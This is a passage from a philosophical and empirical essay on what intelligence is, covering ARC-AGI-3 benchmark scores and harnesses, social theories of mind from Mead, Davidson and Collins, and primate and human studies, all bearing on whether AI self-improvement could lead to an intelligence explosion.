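Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the knowledge that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with, which they call core knowledge. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them have goals, along with a sense of small numbers and simple geometry.

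Chollet assumes so little because his formula compares how much experience learners needed, which is fair only if they started with similar knowledge. Fully measuring what a person or a machine already knows is impractical, so he makes most of that knowledge useless. He would avoid a puzzle about traffic lights, for example, because it would favour anyone who already knew that green means go. He cannot remove the need for prior knowledge entirely, because a learner with no assumptions could not draw any conclusion from a few examples.

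This makes ARC about as free of culture as a test can be. It uses no words or learned symbols such as arrows, and its closest thing to social content is the idea that some objects pursue goals. But the people who take it grew up in a culture, so their results cannot show whether they would have done as well without one.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the latest version. This version replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. To score a machine on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a roughly average successful player took by the number the machine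 took, then squares the result. A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%.

In March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November ARC Prize's *Results* listed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) points out that this score also came from an adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

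The setups differ in their harness, the software around the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. According to ARC Prize, the adapted harness uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long histories. Human players remember their recent thoughts, so it seems fair to let a machine do so too. It would seem less fair if the harness contained advice about the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that much of the intelligence behind the higher score was the researchers' own.

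By Chollet's definition, a full score on ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of intelligence than a win at chess. The test requires learning new games, and GPT-6.2 Astra learned them in about as many actions as people need, or fewer. A machine that pressed buttons until something worked would have scored close to zero.

The score does not measure the model's intelligence, though, because it covers only part of the formula. It uses the number of actions as a stand-in for experience but does not account for priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than such a test assumes should not take it, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text clearly has more. Most of that knowledge is irrelevant to a new game, so the formula does not count it. Practice on similar games would count, however, and a developer could generate millions of such games.

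The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 used the number codes that ARC puzzles assign to colours, although the prompt didn't mention them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones, which should make such practice less useful. How much of GPT-6.2 Astra's score came from efficient learning depends on what OpenAI trained it on.

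A full score is also weak evidence of ability on other kinds of task. Chollet speculated that a machine able to solve the original ARC at a human level would have a range close to that of human thought. He admitted that this might prove as wrong as the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called that model's success impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

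Self-improvement may not mostly require efficient learning. A company that wants faster software does not mind if its AI needed a billion attempts to learn to write it, provided the attempts were cheap. They are cheap when a computer can check the result, for instance by timing the program. *ARC-AGI-3* itself says that current reasoning models can automate any domain in which they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. But nobody can make a billion attempts at choosing a research direction that will pay off in two years. For that, a machine would have to learn a lot from a few cases, and a low score on Chollet's measure would be a real obstacle to self-improvement.

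### Does an explosion need a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and to make bizarre mistakes even where it excels. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems". On their view, a model could get full marks on ARC and then fail at something easy. An image classifier might recognise objects in all sorts of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it.

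They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they deny that it can be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices about how to sort tasks into types, how much each type counts, and how to combine the results. Two equally plausible sets of choices could give the same system very different scores. A high IQ score might indicate broader abilities in humans, but a machine can do well on the same test without having them.

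Pictures of an intelligence explosion often show a curve with time along the bottom and intelligence up the side. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without a linear ordering, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". (An exponential curve also needs numbers, and not only an order.)

Their argument is convincing for systems with very different strengths. It is weaker when one machine is better than another at everything, because that machine ranks higher however one weights the tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine outdoes people in this way by definition, so calling it more intelligent than people doesn't require a single scale.

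In Chalmers's version of the argument, an explosion requires even less, only the growth of some capacity that helps to create systems with more of it. Suppose that each generation of AI does AI research twice as fast as the last, while its ability to judge music or fold laundry stays the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reasonably deny that intelligence had exploded, but AI research would still be accelerating, so that part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "intelligence".

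AI research draws on many abilities, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Comparing two systems at it does not require arbitrary weights for these abilities, because the work determines how much each one counts. One can give both systems the same budget and see which produces a given improvement sooner, much as a client can compare two builders without deciding whether bricklaying matters more than plumbing.

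Uneven abilities can still slow the loop down. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 for writing code and 40 for deciding what to try. A machine that codes 100 times as fast as people but decides no faster will finish in 40.6 days, only about two and a half times as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Strange intelligence is therefore a reason to doubt an explosion only if AI remains weak at something that AI research needs.

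*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to describe self-improving AI without a single scale. It scores a system separately on each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and the system reaches a given level only by passing a threshold in every family. This avoids having to decide how many points of memory are worth a point of social skill. One level, labelled "AGI", requires sustained self-improvement without human help across varied tests. But a system with very poor social skills would miss this level even if it was improving itself very quickly.

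The lack of a single scale is a bigger problem for the usual claim that the intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, and rapid growth in research ability does not guarantee that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses is much more likely.

How likely it is depends on how closely different abilities rise together in AI systems, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in a model's initial training. This suggests that larger training runs have tended to improve many abilities at once. A machine that was very good at AI research might also fix its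 own weaknesses, for example by designing a successor with better vision. This would probably be hardest for abilities that take a long time to test, such as earning someone's trust over several years.

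## Intelligence as a social capacity

On every definition so far, an agent could in principle be highly intelligent without having met anyone. Several philosophers and social scientists think this is impossible, at least for intelligence of the human kind. Their arguments differ in what they require of the agent. In one, it need only understand other minds. In others, it must have communicated with somebody at some point, and in another it must live among human beings.

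### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, complains in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that standard intelligence tests leave out most of intelligence. He says IQ tests reward people for finding patterns and following rules but don't measure "mind-reading", the ability to work out what others think and want. He believes that this ability, together with language, made humans the most successful thinkers on the planet, so a test for a social species should include it.

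He proposes a broader ideal, full-spectrum superintelligence, which requires at least six things:

1. a unified experience of the world, in which the colours, edges and movements that the brain processes separately come together as whole objects
2. a self, or something that does the same job, so that there is somebody to whom the intelligence belongs
3. perspective-taking, including nested thoughts such as "he believes that she hopes that they fear"
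4. a way of telling what is important from what is trivial
5. the ability to reason and solve problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams
6. the pattern-matching and mathematical ability that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks that faster computers clearly improve only the sixth. (He calls it "autistic" intelligence and claims that autistic people cannot read their own minds. That is untrue of autistic people in general, and his argument doesn't need it.)

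The complaint is a fair one against IQ tests, and against the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which theory of mind is worth 2%. It is weaker against the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because understanding people helps an agent achieve many goals. Pearce himself gives this definition as the common meaning of the word, in almost the same terms as Legg and Hutter.

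Pearce's third requirement is a form of social skill, but an agent could meet it without any company, human or otherwise. He therefore supports only a weaker version of the constitutive claim, on which intelligence consists partly in understanding others but not in taking part in their lives.

He also has an argument that no ordinary digital computer could meet the standard:

1. To surpass people in every significant field, a machine must understand and predict conscious beings.
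2. It could do this only by calculating their behaviour from physics, which would take longer than the age of the universe, or by representing their minds from the inside.
3. Representing minds from the inside requires a unified consciousness.
4. Digital computers have no unified consciousness, and programming cannot give them one.

Pearce concludes that a digital computer has no self to understand and no mind to improve. To support the fourth premise, he suggests that quantum states in the brain unify experience. He admits that this view is not mainstream and that the physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such states break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second.

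The second premise is easier to attack, because rejecting it doesn't require a theory of consciousness. A machine might learn to predict people from their past behaviour. Pearce accepts that nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, and that statistical programs can predict stock markets, though fallibly. He doesn't show where this kind of prediction must stop. He says his argument "isn't decisive", and thinks it safest to be agnostic about whether machines will ever match human mind-reading. He also accepts that self-improvement is possible, since he expects people to edit their own genes, become cleverer, and so get better at editing them.

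### Mead and Vygotsky on thought as inner conversation

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) thought that people learn to think by talking to others and then carrying on the conversation in their heads. His *Mind, Self, and Society*, which others compiled after his death from his students' notes and his manuscripts, compares a detective with a bloodhound. The dog can follow a scent that no person could detect, but it cannot tell another dog which scent to look for. The detective can pick out the features that identify a suspect and point them out to a colleague or to himself.

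Mead's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Reflective intelligence means holding back from acting, pointing out to oneself the relevant features of the situation, and choosing among possible responses.
2. To point something out to oneself, one must respond to one's own signals as another person would.
3. One can acquire that ability only by exchanging signals with others and then internalising the exchange.
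4. Reflective intelligence can therefore arise only from social life.

One of Mead's examples is a herd animal that smells danger and runs, unknowingly signalling the others to run too. A man about to shout "fire" feels some of the alarm that the shout will cause, and can stop himself. Speech is especially suited to this kind of anticipation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains, speakers hear their own words much as their listeners do.

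Mead's claim that intelligence is social is mainly about its origin. He says that a self, once formed, could be completely solitary, like a prisoner in solitary confinement for life, with only himself to talk to. In a footnote he goes further and calls intelligence social "to the very core", because its essence is putting oneself in the place of others. But the prisoner can do that in his imagination, so even this stronger claim doesn't require anyone else to be present. The companions he had earlier need not be human either, provided that both sides can exchange signals that mean the same to each.

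The third premise is the weak point. Mead supports it mainly by saying that he knows of no other way a mind could arise. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve present problems by considering possible consequences in the light of experience, a definition that does not mention other people. A robot that has learned the layout of a warehouse and compares several routes before taking the quickest seems to fit that definition, though it has never conversed with anyone.

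The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had a similar picture of how children develop. In *Mind in Society*, he says that speech begins as a means of communication and only later becomes inner speech, which organises the child's thinking. In the same way, children argue with one another before they learn to check their own reasoning. He imagines two ten-year-olds who can each solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With hints and leading questions from an adult, one can solve problems for twelve-year-olds, but the other gets no further than those for nine-year-olds. The zone of proximal development is Vygotsky's term for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. He argues that children will be able to do by themselves tomorrow what they can do with help today.

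However, Mead thought that thought could not exist before language, and Vygotsky disagreed. In *Thinking and Speaking*, Vygotsky cites the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which fitted one stick into another to reach fruit outside their cage. Infants of ten to twelve months solve similar problems before they can talk. Vygotsky concluded that thought and speech have separate roots and join only at about the age of two. The apes did have trouble when they could not see the stick and the fruit at a single glance.

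Vygotsky therefore makes the origin claim only for the higher kinds of thinking. He has human company in mind, since the help children get comes from adults and more capable children who already know the culture. But describing how children develop does not rule out something else developing differently, just as fish can swim without the teaching most people need.

### Davidson's triangulation

In the essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argues that a creature that has never communicated with another cannot think. By thinking, he means having beliefs, desires, intentions and other attitudes towards how things are or might be. Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* distinguishes two arguments in Davidson's work, one about the idea of truth and the other about what thoughts refer to.

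The first has two premises.

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, and so must understand that a belief can be false.
2. A creature can have that concept only if it has language.

Davidson defends the first premise with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, finds the pocket empty, and is surprised. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he must realise that his earlier belief was false. Davidson thinks any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

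Davidson supports the second premise only with an analogy. Somebody bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in, but working out its distance would take a second sighting from another place, as when surveyors triangulate. Similarly, two speakers who compare their responses to an object can understand that it exists independently of what either of them thinks. Davidson admits that he cannot prove there is no other way to arrive at this idea.

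The second argument begins with a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The dog might be responding to the bell, to the vibrating air or to the nerves in its ears, and its behaviour would be the same in each case. People say it is responding to the bell because they notice bells too. Davidson holds that without a second creature, nothing would settle which of these the dog was responding to. When two creatures respond both to the bell and to each other, one can draw a line from each to the cause of its response, and the lines meet at the bell. On his view, a creature that had always been alone would have no thoughts about anything in particular, and so would have no thoughts.

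Davidson's view is closer to an origin claim than a constitutive one, because it requires a thinker to have communicated with someone in the past but not to have company now. It sounds constitutive because he is describing what thinking is, not how children happen to learn it. He rules out only what he calls the pure case of Robinson Crusoe, a castaway who has never communicated with anyone. Any two creatures could meet the requirement to communicate if they find the same things similar and can interpret each other. They need not share a language, since Davidson imagines a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, who still understand each other. Two machines could presumably meet his conditions.

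The best objection is probably the one in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*. According to its abstract, the arguments show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must ever have done so. If a castaway who had always been alone began comparing observations with her rescuers within a few weeks of meeting them, it would be strange to insist that she had never had a thought before they arrived.

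Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether adding a second creature would solve the problem if one creature alone has no thoughts. When two dogs respond to the same bell, their responses have other common causes too, such as the hand that rings it, so comparing the responses may not single out the bell. Verheggen has defended Davidson against Ludwig. Defenders can say that the two arguments work together, because settling what a thought is about requires both a common cause and creatures with some idea of getting things right. But the second argument then depends on the first, including the step that Davidson could not prove.

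### Collins on growing up in a community

The sociologist Harry Collins is the only one of these writers whose argument is chiefly about computers. He says in *Artifictional Intelligence* that a computer would have to participate fully in ordinary human society before it could speak a language fluently, pass a demanding Turing test and match human intelligence. (In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.) He adds that gradual improvements to current techniques will not be enough.

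His reason is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. Some of it is bodily, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, and a machine could acquire that. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect, when it is acceptable to push in and what a driver's wave means. Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins as saying that this takes flexible learning, because customs differ between countries. His argument has three main premises:

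1. Full human-like intelligence, including fluent language, requires knowing what is appropriate in circumstances that no rule anticipated.
2. That knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does.
3. One can acquire it, and keep it up to date, only by sharing in the community's life.

The third premise is a claim about origins, but it also requires continuing membership, which puts Collins closer to the constitutive claim than Mead or Davidson are. He also requires the company to be human, as one would expect from a thesis about human-like intelligence.

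It is less clear how much sharing in social life Collins requires for intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers need bodies to be intelligent. Collins (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, replied that they cannot need much of a body, because otherwise physically disabled people would be unintelligent. He holds that a shared language is enough for sharing in social life.

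Collins's critics can reply that if conversation passes on so much tacit knowledge, records of conversations may pass on much of it too. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledged "startling improvements" in how machines handle language, and considered that machines might eventually acquire an equivalent of a child's early socialisation. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) still places the intelligence in the humans, not the models.

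*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins blurs the distinction between knowledge and what the knowledge is about. For example, a cyclist may be unable to say how she balances, although a physicist can describe the forces completely. A machine might therefore get the same results as people by knowing something else, even if nobody can write down what people know.

### Four hard cases

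**A lifelong solitary.** Suppose a woman has lived alone on a remote island for seventy years, since her parents died there when she was eight. She has forgotten everyone she ever met, but she still builds traps, plans for the winter and argues with herself about where to fish. Almost anyone would call her intelligent, so her case is a serious problem for the constitutive claim in its plain form. It is no problem for Davidson, because she did once talk with other people, even though she has forgotten it. Mead can also accept her as intelligent, although he says that people cannot keep up an inner conversation indefinitely without seeking an audience, and she has kept one up alone for seventy years.

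Collins's difficulty is the demand that people keep their knowledge up to date. The woman would be helpless in city traffic and her speech would sound old-fashioned. He could say that she no longer has the intelligence of a full member of society, but it seems more natural to say that she is as intelligent as ever but out of touch.

Most octopuses live alone, and the mother usually dies around when her eggs hatch, so nobody teaches the young. Yet octopuses learn to open jars to get food. This challenges Mead's conclusion that there can be no thought without language, and Davidson's premise that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Mead could answer that animals can behave very intelligently without a self, and that they find new combinations of actions only by trial and error. Davidson could answer that we explain the octopus as if it had beliefs because we have no better explanation.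 He compares this to someone who knows nothing about missiles and thinks that a heat-seeking one wants to destroy a plane.

Both answers are consistent, but it is hard to see what an octopus could do that would count against them. Vygotsky avoids this difficulty because he already accepts that animals can solve practical problems without speech. The octopus is not a counterexample to the origin claim about *general* intelligence, because its abilities are much narrower than a person's, though experiments would have to determine how much narrower.

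Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and writes what look like philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still holds that Swampman means nothing by its words and has no thoughts, because it did not learn the words from anyone or anything.

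Swampman casts doubt on every premise that requires a history. If it can do all that Davidson could, its lack of a past may affect how we should describe it, but not what it can do. It also casts doubt on Mead's third premise, since it can apparently talk to itself without ever having talked to anyone else. Mead could fairly reply that such coincidences don't happen, and that anybody who made a copy on purpose would be copying the results of the original's social life. This reply preserves the origin claim but makes it much easier for machines to meet, because once one program has learned from people, engineers can copy it as often as they like. Davidson says in a footnote that an artificially created thing could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history.

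**A perfect modeller that cares about nobody.** Suppose an optimiser predicts exactly what people will think, feel and do, and uses this only to pursue its own goal. Such an optimiser would challenge Pearce's view that a full-spectrum superintelligence would care about others because it understood them. He grants that sociopaths know their victims suffer and "just don't care", but he thinks their knowledge is incomplete. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition, feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. Pearce argues that a mind with a perfected form of this condition could not wantonly hurt anyone.

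This argument has two gaps. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can accurately predict how a patient with one will behave, so accurate prediction may not require sharing the pain. And a machine that did share it would have a reason to end the feeling, which it could do by looking away or by killing the patient painlessly. Pearce would say that an optimiser that felt nothing was not a full-spectrum superintelligence, because it wouldn't know what pain is like. But if it can predict people perfectly without that knowledge, the disagreement is about a kind of understanding that doesn't affect what it can do to them.

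Mead's and Davidson's accounts can accommodate the optimiser if it learned by communicating with people, since neither requires it to be kind. Collins would have to decide whether it counts as embedded in society. A spy can know a country's customs as well as a loyal citizen, so if membership in a society requires loyalty, membership does not explain fluency.

### Would any of this stop a machine from improving machines?

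Davidson discusses Arthur, a creature invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur hatches alone on Earth and never meets anyone. One day he heats a strange metal but cannot hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. If Davidson's argument is sound, Arthur has no beliefs, even though he shaped the metal. Likewise, a machine that had never communicated with anyone could produce faster chips by testing designs and keeping the better ones, even if we could not say that it believed or understood anything. An AI system that converses with its developers, however, may meet Davidson's condition for having beliefs.

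Pearce's argument has a stronger conclusion. If he is right, no digital computer could investigate conscious experience, so none could surpass people in every field. That would limit what an intelligence explosion could produce, but it would not stop the loop of self-improvement. His remark that a computer has no self to improve relies on an ambiguity in the word "self", because a program can help write a better program whether or not it has conscious experience. Pearce also says that programming AI requires the sixth ability on his list, which is the one he agrees faster computers improve.

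If Mead's argument is sound, a machine that had never exchanged signals with anyone could not analyse a problem and plan a solution. It would have to find improvements by trial and error. This would slow it down, perhaps a great deal, but natural selection produced the eye without planning, and a computer can run trials much faster than evolution can. A machine that had learned from people would not face this limit, even if it later worked alone.

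Vygotsky's account suggests a different worry, which he did not discuss. If minds develop with help from more capable ones, a machine that had overtaken everybody would have no more capable mind to learn from, and its self-improvement might stall. But humanity's knowledge has grown without a more capable teacher, so help from equals and failed experiments must sometimes be enough.

Collins's argument bears most directly on AI research. A newcomer to a laboratory learns from colleagues which odd results to pursue and which to blame on the equipment, and nobody writes all of this down. If progress in AI depends on such knowledge, a machine outside the research community will do the work badly, whether or not we call it intelligent. Researchers could test this by giving a machine only the written records of a project and seeing how well it continued the work. Failure would count only against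 an isolated machine. One that worked with human researchers every day might have the social contact Collins requires, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* expects the explosion to come from such mixed groups of humans and machines. His requirement would become a serious obstacle if machines got so far ahead that no human community knew how to do what they were doing, although by then the machines might be learning from one another.

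## What studies of people and other animals show

Mead, Davidson and Collins argued mainly from what thinking and language seem to require. Biologists and psychologists have instead compared species, given apes and toddlers the same tests, and watched groups solve problems. Their findings bear mostly on the origin claim (that general intelligence can arise only through social life) and the collective claim (that human intelligence belongs mostly to groups and cultures).

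### Brain size and group size

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. In *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), Dunbar argues that an organ that uses so much energy will evolve only if it brings a large benefit. He proposes that in primates the benefit was social. A monkey has to keep track of who is allied with whom, and the number of pairs rises from 10 in a group of 5 to 1,225 in a group of 50. The main rival explanation is food. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so animals that eat it may need better memories than animals that eat leaves.

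Dunbar's evidence concerns the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, divided its volume by that of the rest of the brain and compared this ratio with average group size in 36 genera of primates. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variance. The line that fitted best was

log(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(CR)

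where N is the group size and CR is the neocortex ratio. A ratio of 2 predicts a group of about 13, and a ratio of 4 predicts about 136. The human ratio of 4.1 gives 148, which is where the popular idea that people can maintain about 150 relationships comes from.

That figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 100 to 231, and Dunbar admitted that statisticians frown on extending a line so far beyond the data. He then looked for human groups of the right size and found that hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers lived in groups of three sizes, averaging about 38, 148 and 1,155. The middle one fits remarkably well, but he had asked only whether any kind of group matched the prediction, which is not a hard test to pass with three to choose from.

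Dunbar also found in 1998 that neocortex size was unrelated to the share of fruit in the diet or the size of an animal's range. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, which Alex DeCasien and colleagues published in 2017, reached the opposite conclusion. Their sample covered more than 140 species, over three times as many as previous studies, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but group size and mating system made no difference.

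The two sides partly measured different things, since Dunbar used the neocortex and DeCasien the whole brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life correlates with neocortex size and absolute brain size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded that both matter, in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Most replications of Dunbar's correlation reused the same brain measurements, as *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* points out, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests.

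The hypothesis does worse outside the primates. African mole-rats range from solitary species to species that breed cooperatively in colonies, but otherwise live in similar ways. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports that the solitary species tend to have more forebrain neurons than the social ones. Bears are mostly solitary too, and *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that they have relatively large brains, although the same study found that more social carnivores have a larger cerebrum for their size.

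*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* cites Dunbar for the claim that primate intelligence scaled with group size, "not habitat difficulty". The later studies don't support such a firm contrast, and none of these studies measured intelligence directly.

Even if Dunbar is entirely right about primates, little follows about other minds. If DeCasien is right instead, that wouldn't mean a machine has to look for fruit to become intelligent. Both theories explain why natural selection favoured large brains even though smaller ones use much less energy. They don't show that a mind needs the same history to be intelligent, just as a company's reasons for buying more chips don't affect how well the chips work.

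### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people simply have more general intelligence than apes or have a special talent for learning from others. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward when someone moved its container. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had just demonstrated.

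If people just had more of everything, the children should have done better throughout. They did better mainly on the social tasks:

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| – social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| – communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| – understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

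In one physical task, which involved using a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children are about as good as chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and that they overtake them later because they are so much better at absorbing what other people know. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, draw out an implication: a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not be very different from an ape in its thinking. (Michael Tomasello worked on both studies.)

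The averages make the result look clearer than it is. Social learning counts for a third of the social score, but the researchers measured it with one task, which each subject tried three times. Without that task, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children were also better at three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

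Another worry is that humans ran all the tests, which might have disadvantaged the apes in the social ones. Tomasello and Moll reply that earlier studies had found no difference between human and ape demonstrators on many of these tasks, and that the children were shyer than either species of ape.

Age seems a more serious problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The toddlers already matched them at physical reasoning with most of their development still ahead, so some of their later improvement might come from a maturing brain and not from culture. Separating the two would require the desert-island experiment, which nobody could ethically carry out.

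The study is good evidence that a talent for learning from others appears early in people and that apes largely lack it. The talent gives a child access to knowledge that already exists. A mind with some other way of getting that knowledge might not need the same talent, and a mind with better physical reasoning than any toddler might discover much of it alone.

### Knowledge that accumulates

Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a mechanism that turns one way and does not slip back. People learn a technique, somebody improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. He thinks the ratchet depends on an unusual willingness to share goals. Tomasello and Moll describe experiments in which an adult worked or played with a young chimpanzee or a toddler and then suddenly stopped. The three chimpanzees never tried to get the adult to carry on, even when they stood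 to gain food. Every toddler in a similar experiment did so at least once. However, three chimpanzees are a very small sample, and all of them were raised by people.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on the accumulated knowledge itself. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), he describes European explorers who had to live without local knowledge. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61. On the way back, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek with little food. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later found the plant themselves, ground up its spore cases and ate large amounts, but they kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills had died by early July. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in, and a rescue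 party found him in September.

The probable explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's method of preparing the flour seems to have removed much of the danger, but the explorers did not copy all the steps. They were also short of other food, so it isn't certain how much harm the nardoo did.

A lone newcomer would find this very hard to work out, because nardoo fills the stomach, the harm builds up over weeks, and a starving traveller has many other reasons to feel weak. The Yandruwandha did not need to know about vitamins. If families who prepared the flour in a certain way stayed healthier, and others copied them, the method could spread without anybody understanding why it worked. Somebody must have performed each step for the first time, but perhaps nobody ever understood the whole method, which is a problem for Bostrom's remark that every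 invention had to pass through some human intellect.

Three exhausted men failed to rediscover the method within a few weeks, though one of them might have succeeded with a few healthy years. But living at Cooper Creek required solving hundreds of such problems, and nobody has time to solve them all from scratch. This supports the collective claim, at least for knowledge. Most of what a competent adult can do depends on discoveries that other people made.

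It also shows why people need culture so badly. They die, they cannot copy their memories into their children, and they get few chances to learn which foods poison them slowly. An investigator who could feed differently prepared flour to separate groups of animals for several months would probably find the safe method without any tradition. A machine that can keep its records indefinitely and run many trials at once is better placed than Burke was, but only for questions it can answer by running many trials. Where results take years and each trial uses a lot of resources, it would need inherited knowledge nearly as much as he did.

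### Reasoning as argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge other people's arguments. If so, people should be biased when they look for reasons for their own opinions, but fairly good at spotting flaws in other people's arguments. They should therefore reason better in groups whose members disagree.

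The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

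In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a puzzle of this kind to 143 students. Only 3 of the 32 students who worked alone (9%) got it right, compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six (75%).

We should expect groups to do somewhat better than individuals, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle and explain it to the rest. If each student has a 9% chance of solving it, about 40% of such groups will contain at least one solver. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that some of them reached the answer by combining partial insights. But 32 people are too few to estimate the individual rate precisely. If the true rate were twice as high, between 65% and 71% of groups would contain a solver, which would account for most of the groups' success.

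These results don't establish that reasoning evolved for argument, because an ability that evolved for solitary planning might also work better when several people pool their efforts. They do support the worry, raised earlier about Good's argument, that a lone machine would keep approving its own mistakes.

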